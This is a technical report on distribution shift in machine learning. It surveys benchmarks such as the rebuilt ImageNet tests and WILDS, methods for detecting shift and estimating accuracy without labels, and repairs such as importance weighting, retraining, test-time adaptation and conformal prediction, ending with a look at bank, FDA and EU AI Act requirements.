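The team had good evidence for this. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who had picked it as a correct example. The average model scored 2.1 points higher than on the old test when they built a new test from the images workers picked most often. It scored 11.8 points lower when they matched the new images to the old ones by this share. The images in both new tests came from the same source, and the team had removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

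In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) use coins to explain a flaw in the matching. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins, and someone flips each coin ten times. About one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads every time. Those coins will appear to match the first pile, but they will land heads only about half the time in later flips.

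Recht and colleagues showed each image to only about ten workers, so the share who picked it could be high by chance. Unsorted Flickr images are usually less clear than ImageNet's, so a high share for a Flickr image was more likely to be due to chance. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, who on average picked the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for this difference left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point loss in accuracy unexplained, give or take 1.5 points.

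About 70% of the loss arose because the test was harder than its makers intended. This is still covariate shift, because the mix of clear and unclear images changed. But the loss is much weaker evidence that models fail on new photographs as clear as the old ones.

### Losses on ten real datasets

The rebuilt tests were meant to involve as little shift as possible. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts of the kind that models meet in use, such as a new hospital or a new country. The measures in the table differ between tasks, but a higher number is always better. (F1 and average precision both reward finding the real cases without raising false alarms.)

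| Task | What the test changes | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife photos | New cameras | F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatments in cell images | New batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Laboratory results for molecules | New structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
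| Wheat heads in field photos | New countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wealth in satellite images | New countries, worse of town and country | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | Accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
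| Code completion | New code collections | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A model's score on data like its training data is an imperfect baseline for the column "without the shift", because the task may simply be harder in the new setting. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to tell apart where farmers plant them densely. Koh and colleagues therefore kept the test images the same where they could and changed the training data. A wheat model trained partly on images from the new countries scored 63.3% there, and one trained without such images scored 49.6%. Both were tested on the same images, so the difficulty of the fields can't explain the difference.

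They could not do this everywhere. The tumour model's 93.2% accuracy was measured at hospitals in its training data, so part of its 22.9-point loss might reflect harder slides at the new hospital. The figures for comments compare the average with the worst group, and those for reviews compare it with the 10th percentile of reviewers, so some gap would appear even without any shift. If a model were equally accurate for every reviewer and each had 75 reviews in the test, chance alone would put the 10th percentile about 7 points below the average.

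Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which models lost a lot, so the table also can't be used to estimate the typical loss. They left out several real shifts that did little harm. In one, a model had to identify the kinds of object in a photograph taken from a car, and changes in weather, time of day and location caused no substantial loss. This is only partly reassuring, because driving also requires locating each object, and earlier studies of the same photographs had found losses on tasks of that kind.

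Koh and colleagues left out another dataset, which records people whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The model predicting whether they had one was much less accurate for some racial groups and places than for others, but distribution shift does not explain this gap. Training a separate model on the groups with the worst results, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, did not help, and these groups already made up more than 90% of the stops. The researchers suspect that the police records for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

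### Accuracy on the line

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found on ImageNet turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared each one's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy after a shift. They first converted each accuracy to a z-score, the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area below it, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On many datasets, the results then fitted

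z after the shift = a × z before the shift + b

with the same a and b for nearly every model. The line explained 98.4% of the variation between models on satellite images and over 99% on the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests. More training data, longer training or a different type of network moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of how this can happen. Suppose two classes each form a round cloud of points with many features, and the shift moves the clouds 30% closer together without changing their spread. Every linear classifier chosen without knowledge of the shift then keeps about 70% of the z-score corresponding to its accuracy. A classifier that was 97.7% accurate drops to 91.9%, and one that was 84.1% accurate drops to 75.8%. The better classifier remains better and loses less accuracy, as on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

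Where the linear relationship holds, a developer can choose between models using an ordinary held-out test, because their ranking will stay the same after the shift. Predicting how much accuracy they will lose is harder, since the line's parameters, a and b, differ between shifts and fitting them takes labelled examples from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a related pattern to estimate accuracy without such labels.

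The line does not always hold. Models that were 95% accurate on tumour slides from the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. This spread remained when each model was averaged over ten training runs, and randomly altering the training images only reduced it. Even on the wildlife photos, which Miller and colleagues count among the successes, the line explained only 54% of the variation for models trained from scratch.

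Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models with higher accuracy before a shift can even have lower accuracy after it. Wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. This is plausibly because a model can fit a wrongly labelled example only by using an irrelevant detail that distinguishes it from its correctly labelled neighbours. Relying on such details may do little harm until a shift changes them. Shortcuts can have the same effect, as with the X-ray networks that learned to recognise the hospital. A developer who suspects either problem can't rely on the held-out test to choose the best model.

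### Splitting a loss by kind of shift

A model's score can fall after a shift because the mix of inputs changed or because the right answers for the same inputs changed, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separated the two causes for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as a lender's records.

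Suppose a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay, and its only input is whether they are salaried or self-employed. The lender then takes it to a new region:

| | Share of applicants, old region | Share, new region | Error rate, old region | Error rate, new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 60% | 30% | 35% |

Overall error rises from 14% to 27%. Part of the rise comes from the larger share of self-employed applicants, for whom the model was always inaccurate. The rest comes from a change in P(Y|X), because applicants of both types now default more often than the model predicts.

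To compare P(Y|X) fairly, the method uses a mix of inputs that both regions share. If an input x makes up a share p(x) of the old data and q(x) of the new, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is small unless x occurs in both. Here the shared mix is 64% salaried and 36% self-employed. The calculation then goes from the old region to the new one in steps:

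1. Moving from the old mix to the shared mix, at the old error rates, raises the error from 14% to 17.2%.
2. Switching to the new error rates, with the shared mix, raises it from 17.2% to 22.2%.
3. Moving from the shared mix to the new mix, at the new error rates, raises it from 22.2% to 27%.

The change in inputs therefore accounts for 3.2 + 4.8 = 8 points of the loss, and the change in P(Y|X) accounts for 5. More old examples of self-employed applicants might help reduce the 8-point loss if the model also had more inputs. Reducing the 5-point loss would require labels from the new region or an input that explains why its applicants default more often.

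Liu and colleagues studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations, and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind. Most research on distribution shift uses images, where the right answer is usually visible. A photographed wheat head, for example, has the same correct label in any country. A row of a table leaves out much of what determines the answer, and the missing factors can differ from place to place. Conclusions from image tests, including accuracy on the line, may therefore not carry over to tables. Trading models, house-price models and the sepsis alarm all rely mainly on tabular data.

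### Training methods meant to withstand shift

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples. When the examples come from several sources, such as several hospitals, a developer can try to use the differences between the sources to prepare the model for a new one. Three well-known methods do this in different ways:

- **Group DRO** gives more weight to whichever source currently has the highest loss.
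- **CORAL** penalises a network when its features have different averages, or vary together differently, from one source to another.
- **Invariant risk minimisation** looks for features for which the same final classifier is best at every source.

Papers had reported steady gains from such methods, but the teams had used different networks and datasets, and some had not explained how they chose settings such as the strength of a penalty. If a team chooses these settings by looking at results from the "new" source, the test no longer measures how well the model handles a source that played no part in its development.

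*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ordinary training, under the same conditions. For each of seven image datasets, the researchers hid one source, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They concluded that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best specialized method.

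Their ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets. On one that mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. That comparison overstates its advantage, because most earlier work on that dataset had used a smaller network. The runs that tested all nine methods under equal conditions are better evidence. Unequal comparisons are still in use: the 2025 survey by Tamang and colleagues also ranks methods by the best figures in each method's own paper, without running them again.

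One possible reply is that the seven datasets were a poor test, because most offered only a few sources to learn from. The WILDS datasets have many more, including over 200 cameras in the wildlife training data. Koh and colleagues tried all three special methods on most of them and got much the same result:

| | Ordinary training | CORAL | Invariant risk minimisation | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
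| Wildlife photos | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour slides | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Satellite land use | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Toxic comments were the exception. The groups on which the model did badly were already in the training data but were rare, so giving them more weight helped, as it would help a pedestrian detector trained on few night images. Koh and colleagues attribute the other two methods' gains on this dataset to the extra weight that their versions of those methods also gave to rare groups. Even so, the best result was far below the 92.2% average across all comments.

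The two teams disagree about how to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results by checking models on more data from the training sources. Koh and colleagues did at least as well by checking them on a source used in neither training nor the final test. They suggest that this works better when the sources are numerous and fairly similar, because a model's performance on one new camera is then a good predictor of its performance on the next.

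On the tumour slides, results from repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. Given that variation, the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO is too small to show that either method is better. A hospital that trained only one model could easily have got one much better or worse than average by chance.

A more specific method did help with another kind of hospital data. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. They trained their model on patients admitted on weekdays and tested it on those admitted at weekends, when doctors order tests in a different pattern. The model also predicted when the next tests would come and which of 21 tests they would include. This made it more accurate after the shift than models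 that did not account for the pattern.

The result goes against the common advice to discard such patterns because they vary between hospitals. Having doctors' orders among its inputs made the sepsis alarm look better than it was, because the alarm was supposed to warn doctors before they suspected anything. A forecast of death can still be useful after doctors have ordered tests, so the two findings need not conflict. Weekends are also a mild shift compared with a different hospital or country, where the same pattern of orders might mean something else.

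### What pretraining on varied data changed

Most of these results date from before 2022. Developers now pretrain the leading models on enormous collections of text and images, then adapt them to particular tasks. This varied pretraining should reduce the damage from covariate shift, because fewer inputs will be unfamiliar.

Early evidence on pretraining was mixed. Miller and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained only on the task's data. Pretraining raised accuracy both before and after the shift. On satellite images, though, the pretrained networks lost about as much accuracy as other models that were equally accurate before the shift. On wildlife photos, the relationship between accuracy before and after the shift was different for pretrained networks. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's photographs show animals and objects from many angles,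 which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellites, which always look straight down. On the tumour slides, pretraining did not make results at the new hospital any easier to predict from the old results.

If that explanation is right, pretraining helps most when its data include the kind of variation found in the new setting. Larger datasets include more kinds of variation, but none includes next year's house prices or a disease that has not yet appeared. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues still treat distribution shift as one of nine main problems for the reliable and responsible use of large pretrained models.

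The effect has also become harder to measure. Recht and colleagues put their new ImageNet images online in 2019, so a model trained on later web data may have learned from them. A high score on such a test could mean that the model copes well with unfamiliar images, that its training data contained many similar images and so there was hardly any shift, or that it had memorised the answers. Only memorisation would make the score illegitimate, but an outsider who can't inspect the training data can't tell which explanation is right.

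### Easy questions and consistent answers

Test makers can keep new questions secret. In November 2026, researchers at Google published a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, and kept 432 of them private (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They wrote the questions in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the details but keep the task and difficulty the same. An original might be to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

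The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The team also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. By this measure, the five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Requiring 16 correct answers would lower any score that wasn't already 100%. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time if its errors were independent. The real figures are higher because the errors cluster on certain questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions had only 11 wrong answers in total. Checking one company's model against another's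 would therefore have been unreliable.

The test does not compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, so it does not measure loss from distribution shift. The team also kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so models should make fewer errors on everyday questions. People working alone without a calculator got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower score than the leading models got on the whole test.

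Still, some of the errors look like effects of the training data. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed a crucial detail. The well-known version is presumably far more common in the training data, so the usual answer is nearly always correct during training.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and most were mistakes about positions, directions or the number of objects. Longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When the team cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 on vision. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions.

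Driving and medical imaging also depend on perception, but this test did not cover the specialised systems they mostly use. In recent medical results, the eye-screening products tested in London each did about equally well across groups of patients, but a COVID-19 model did worse on a second set of patients from the same institution. Waymo's 2026 recall filings describe cars that failed to recognise construction zones, but they do not report how often the cars recognised such zones before and after the company expanded onto freeways, and both figures are needed to compare the loss with those in WILDS.

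## Monitoring and repairing a model after release

Researchers in the controlled tests had labelled examples from before and after the shift, but the operator of a released model usually has them only from before. The operator therefore has to detect the shift, estimate how much accuracy the model has lost and choose a repair from the new inputs and the model's answers to them.

### Comparing batches of data

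A two-sample test measures whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. For a single number, such as a detector's confidence, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It compares the share of old cases at or below each value z, written F_old(z), with the same share of new cases, and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 10% of old images and 25% of new ones have a confidence of 0.7 or less, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is at least 0.15. With 100 images in each batch, chance alone produces a gap of 0.19 or more about one time in 20, so a gap of 0.15 is weak evidence of a shift. With 1,000 images in each batch, that threshold falls to 0.06, and the same gap is strong evidence. With 10,000 it falls to 0.02, and the test starts to detect changes too small to matter.

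An image contains thousands of numbers, so an operator has to summarise it before testing. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of doing this on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered the new images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class. The best summary was the classifier's own output, its probability for each of the ten classes. They ran one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test per class, with a stricter limit so that the ten tests together would raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This is how often they detected the alterations:

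| New images | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Removing images of one class, a label shift, was hard to detect. The method found it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

Testing a model's outputs for shift takes little extra work because the operator already has them. But a network that wrongly labels foggy roads as empty gives the same outputs as it would on roads that really are empty, so the test can miss the failure. The test also assumes independent cases, but consecutive frames from one drive are correlated, so 1,000 of them contain far less information than 1,000 frames from different drives. Rabanser and colleagues left that problem for later work.

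### Harmless alarms and silent failures

Two of the shifts that the team found did no damage. In one, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The statistical test for shift detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The other shift was in the standard collection of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed was randomly divided into training and test images. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right and those in the test set are rounder, a difference that is highly statistically significant but has no practical importance.

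These tests can also miss failures, which is worse. None of them can detect a pure concept shift, and a test on the whole batch can miss a failure confined to a small group of inputs, such as night images.

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies of monitoring and found practitioners complaining that alarms don't show what caused them. In their example, an online shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and an alarm goes off when page visits by younger users suddenly drop. If the shop is running a campaign aimed at older customers, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young customers behave, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed the format of the logs, the engineer should repair the pipeline. The drop looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check other sources,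 such as the marketing calendar and the error logs.

Frequent false alarms are a problem for engineers as well as drivers. An operator who tests 100 inputs every day at the 5% level should expect five false alarms a day even if nothing changes. Engineers often replace these tests with their own rules, such as raising an alarm if the share of premium accounts moves by more than ten percent. According to the survey, the reasons for these rules are often recorded only in chat messages or personal notes. The survey's account of the problem is convincing, but it can't show how common good practice is because it selected studies that used information from outside the model.

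Labeling a few cases is one way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Rabanser's team trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from old ones, then checked the original model on the images that looked most distinctively new. They had to label only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The check is deliberately pessimistic, since those images may be a small part of the batch, and it requires someone who can label them correctly.

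### When the answers arrive late

Although a radiologist can label an X-ray today, no one can yet label a loan that may default next year. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a music streaming service with a similar delay. Seven days before a subscription expires, a model predicts whether the customer will fail to renew within 30 days of expiry. The operator learns the outcome 37 days after the prediction, and the model keeps making predictions in the meantime.

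The operator needs enough labelled cases to tell a real decline in accuracy from chance. If the usual error rate is 10%, about 250 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise to 11% under the same conditions takes about 5,700 cases.

The first outcomes to arrive are also not typical. Among loans issued last month, only those that the borrower has already repaid or stopped paying have a known outcome. A lender should therefore compare these early outcomes with those that older loans had produced by the same age, not with the outcomes of all older loans.

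Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If the streaming service offers a discount to a customer who was about to leave, and the customer stays, the correct prediction will look like a false alarm in the records. The service can avoid this by withholding the discount from a small random group, but it will lose some of those customers.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A model's confidence offers a faster, rougher answer. The simplest estimate takes the model's average confidence as its accuracy, but models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a correction called average thresholded confidence:

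1. Test the model on held-out labelled examples from the old distribution. Say it gets 10% of 10,000 wrong.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of these examples fall below, say 0.62. They need not be the same examples that the model got wrong.
3. Count how many new, unlabelled examples fall below 0.62. If 23% do, the estimated accuracy is 77%.

The table gives the average size of the error in each estimate, in percentage points of accuracy. For both methods, the team first adjusted the model's confidence scores to match its accuracy on old data.

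| Shift | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Land use in satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Genetic treatments in cell images | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last two rows give results for kinds of animal or object that belong to a known category but did not occur in training. An estimate that is off by 18 points is of little use, and new kinds of input are what worry an operator most. On ordinary photographs, though, the method is accurate enough to be worth running, and it needs almost no resources.

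Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every shift. Even an operator who knew the old distribution and the new inputs perfectly could work out an arbitrary model's accuracy only with an assumption that determines the new P(Y|X). Without one, two different sets of right answers could fit everything the operator knows. Any method would then give the same estimate for both, even though some model is more accurate under one than under the other.

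Suppose the model in the clinic from the start of the report diagnoses an infection whenever a patient coughs. Its error was 10.5% when 13.5% of patients coughed, and the share of coughing patients then rises to 31%. If this is covariate shift, so that a coughing patient is as likely to be infected as before, the error is now 22.6%. If it is label shift caused by an epidemic, the error is 13%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so a method that estimates the error from the inputs alone can't be right in both.

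Thresholded confidence estimates accuracy as the share of predictions above a confidence threshold, which is set so that the share below it equals the error rate on the original labeled data. The method assumes that the same threshold will match the error rate on new data. In a pure concept shift, the correct labels change but the distribution of inputs does not, so the method always returns the old accuracy.

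### A limit on the loss, and the term nobody can see

Theory can also limit how bad the new error can be. The best-known result is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For models that choose between two answers, and leaving out a term for chance in finite samples, it is

new error ≤ old error + d/2 + λ

The distance d depends only on inputs. Any two models of the type in use may disagree with each other at different rates on old and new inputs. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of models, is d/2. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of old error and new error that any single model of this type can reach, and h* is the model that reaches it.

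The proof takes three steps:

1. If the model in use is wrong on a new input, either h* is wrong there or the two disagree. So the new error is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on new inputs.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on old inputs plus d/2.
3. When they disagree on an old input, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on old inputs is at most the sum of their old errors.

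Adding these up gives the old error, d/2 and the two errors of h*, which make up λ.

An operator can measure the old error from old labels. The distance d can be estimated without labels. Calculating it exactly is usually too hard, so in practice people train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and check how well it does. But λ depends on the correct labels for the new inputs. If every correct label flips while the inputs stay the same, a previously perfect model is wrong every time, even though d is zero. In that case λ equals 1 and accounts for all of the error.

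Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough new labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt an old model. In their own tests, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they assumed that λ was negligible. This is reasonable for reviews, because "waste of money" is a complaint whether the product is a book or a blender, but it would have been a bad assumption for house prices in the summer of 2021. The limit on error is also loose. For a model trained on book reviews and used on clothing reviews, the distance term alone was above one half, the error rate expected from guessing, although larger distances did go with larger losses.

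Chen and Xia's newer limit also covers predictions such as prices and has no term like λ, but an operator still needs new labels to estimate the limit.

### Importance weighting

If the shift is a covariate shift, the operator can correct for it with old labels. Write p(x) for the share of old cases with input x, q(x) for the share of new cases, and L(x) for the model's average loss on that input. The expected loss in use is

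Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x)

The right-hand side is an average over old cases, each weighted by q(x)/p(x). The equation requires L(x) to be the same before and after the shift, which is true if P(Y|X) has not changed. It also requires every kind of input in the new data to occur in the old data, since otherwise p(x) is zero and there are no old cases to weight.

The pedestrian detector's old images were 95% day and 5% night, and its new ones are half and half. Each night image gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each day image 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. The weighted error is

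0.95 × 0.53 × 1% + 0.05 × 10 × 20% = 0.5% + 10% = 10.5%

which is the true error on the new mix, obtained without labelling a new image.

The price is precision. A common measure of how much information weighted data contain is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For 1,000 old images, 950 by day and 50 by night, it is

1,000² / (950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190

so the images are worth about 190 unweighted ones. Nearly everything depends on the 50 night images. The detector should get 10 of them wrong, but by chance it could easily be 5 or 15, and the estimate would then be 5.5% or 15.5%.

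Real inputs don't come sorted into day and night, so the operator has to estimate the weights. One method mixes equal numbers of old and new images and trains a classifier to estimate the probability c that an image is new, which gives the image a weight of c/(1 − c). Of every 55 night images in such a mixture, 50 are new, so c is 50/55 and the weight is 10, as before. Many people also cap the weights to make the estimate steadier. A cap of 5 would double the effective sample size here, but the estimated error would be 7.3%.

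Weighting the training examples in the same way helps a simple model, such as a straight line fitted to curved data. It helps less with a large network that fits every training example regardless of the weighting.

### Population changes and pipeline faults

Importance weighting can make predictions worse if the data have changed for a different reason. In the churn example, suppose that 20% of customers used to show no listening activity, and that 40% of these left, compared with 5% of the others. The software then fails to match half of all customers' accounts to their activity records and fills the gaps with zeros, so 60% of customers now appear inactive. Weighting the old data to match that share gives a prediction that 26% of customers will leave. The true figure is still 12%, because nobody's behaviour has changed. Most of the customers who appear inactive are really active, and only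 17% of those who appear inactive will leave.

Like the mix-up of Celsius and Fahrenheit, this is formally a concept shift, but the fix is to repair the link between the tables. In the 2026 paper, Leest and colleagues simulated both situations with the streaming data and compared the estimated F1 score with the true one. When customers really became less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 with weighting and by 0.12 when it assumed no change. When the records failed to match, it was off by 0.16 with weighting and by 0.09 when it assumed no change.

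One method for estimating a model's accuracy after a data fault copies the fault onto old labelled data. If a field has gone missing in 60% of new cases, the method deletes that field from 60% of old cases. It then applies importance weights based only on inputs the fault could not have affected, and measures the model's accuracy on the weighted data. Across twelve tabular datasets with missing inputs, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for ordinary importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change.

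The method also estimates how much each repair would help by rerunning the test with one fault removed. In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, the most visible fault was often not the most harmful. In week 6, customer profiles failed to load in a large share of cases, but fixing this would have helped little. A less noticeable change in how the software coded payment methods was doing more damage. In week 12, repairing the out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

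These are favourable conditions, because the team created the faults and, in most tests, gave the method a description of them. Even so, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. That fall was already in the real data, and the paper does not establish its cause.

### Retraining

Retraining on new labelled data is the most general repair, and the only one here that can correct a real concept shift. It assumes that the near future will resemble the latest labelled data. If labels take 37 days to arrive, the model is always trained on market data at least 37 days old. Zillow had to wait months for its labels, which were resale prices.

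As in trading, an operator also has to decide how much old data to keep. Ben-David's team studied a model that minimises

α × (error on new examples) + (1 − α) × (error on old examples)

and worked out which α gives the best guarantee. For a linear model with 1,600 word counts as inputs, and a distance between old and new reviews typical of their data, old examples help only up to a point. With more than about 3,130 labelled new reviews, the best choice is to ignore the old ones, even if there are infinitely many. Any lasting difference between old and new data adds an error that more old data can't remove. The calculation minimises a loose upper limit and not the error itself, but the real error curves had a similar shape.

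Retraining on faulty data builds the fault into the model. A churn model retrained while the records fail to match would learn that an inactive customer has a 17% chance of leaving. Once someone repairs the link, the true figure returns to 40% and the retrained model's estimate is too low. The operator should therefore rule out a pipeline fault before retraining. If no safe repair is ready, the operator can return to an older model or restrict the conditions of use, as Waymo did with freeways.

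### Adapting without new labels

Some methods adjust a model while it is running, using only the inputs it receives. The simplest corrects for a new disease rate, and works if the shift is a pure label shift.

A second method recalculates the constants a network uses to scale its features. Many networks subtract a feature's training average and divide by its standard deviation. For example, a brightness feature might average 100 by day with a standard deviation of 20, and 40 at night with a standard deviation of 10. A pedestrian who is one standard deviation brighter than average then has a value of 120 by day and 50 at night. If the network still uses the daytime constants at night, it scales 50 to −2.5, which looks like dark background. Constants calculated from night images scale it to +1, the same as by day.

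The rescaling assumes that the light has changed but the mix of scenes has not. If the car is waiting at a crossing full of people, the pedestrians raise the average, and the rescaling removes part of the signal that shows they are there.

Tent, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts a network to make its predictions on new inputs more confident. Good models are usually confident, so making an uncertain one more confident should improve it. This works if most of the network's initial predictions are right. Otherwise, it makes the network more confident in its mistakes, and in the extreme the network can give every image the same label with complete certainty. Operators should therefore keep a labelled sample to check the adapted model, which removes some of the advantage of adapting without labels.

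### Conformal prediction

An operator who can't make a model more accurate can at least make it admit more uncertainty. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. For house prices it works like this:

1. Keep 99 sold houses out of training and calculate the model's error on each.
2. Sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest, say $40,000.
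3. Give each new estimate as a range of $40,000 either way.

If the next house comes from the same distribution, the model's error on it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the error has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true however bad the model is, but a bad model produces wide ranges.

The guarantee is an average over all houses. The range might contain the price for 92% of ordinary houses but only 52% of unusual ones. The average is then 90% if 5% of houses are unusual, but 72% if half are. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that importance weights restore the guarantee under covariate shift, if the weights are correct. They don't help when the relation between a house's features and its price changes.

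Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about the shift. After each right answer arrives, it changes the miss rate it aims for:

new aim = old aim + 0.01 × (10% − miss)

where a miss counts as 100% and a hit as 0%. A miss lowers the aim by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.1. The two balance when one answer in ten is a miss. The aim can't drift far without producing either constant hits or constant misses, which push it back. After 10,000 answers, the overall miss rate must be within one percentage point of 10%, whatever happened in the meantime.

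This guarantee is still weak for anyone who has to act on a particular day, because the method can miss repeatedly during a crisis and compensate later with ranges too wide to be useful. It also requires the true outcomes soon after the predictions, and a company that buys houses doesn't get them that quickly.

### What authorities require after release

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011 that many US banks had built their procedures around. Two other bank regulators issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve, and one of them, the OCC, announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

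The agencies describe ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. If it doesn't, a bank may adjust its outputs, recalibrate it or rebuild it. The agencies also recommend comparing outputs with real outcomes, monitoring models bought from vendors and looking at risks that several models share because they use the same data or assumptions.

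The guidance is not compulsory, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. That exclusion is hard to defend on risk grounds, since novelty is a reason to monitor a model more closely. The guidance does not cover hedge funds or home-buying companies such as Zillow.

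In medicine, a device manufacturer may need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it changes a model. This protects patients from careless updates but slows repairs. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, a plan includes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of a model that detects pneumonia could, for example, plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the update only if it still detected 95% of cases in an independent test. The maker could not use that plan to make the model detect a different disease. A plan permits these repairs but doesn't by itself require them, and it covers only shifts that someone foresaw.

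Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Under another article, which resembles the American device plans, a system that keeps learning after release needs no new assessment for changes that its provider specified at the first one.

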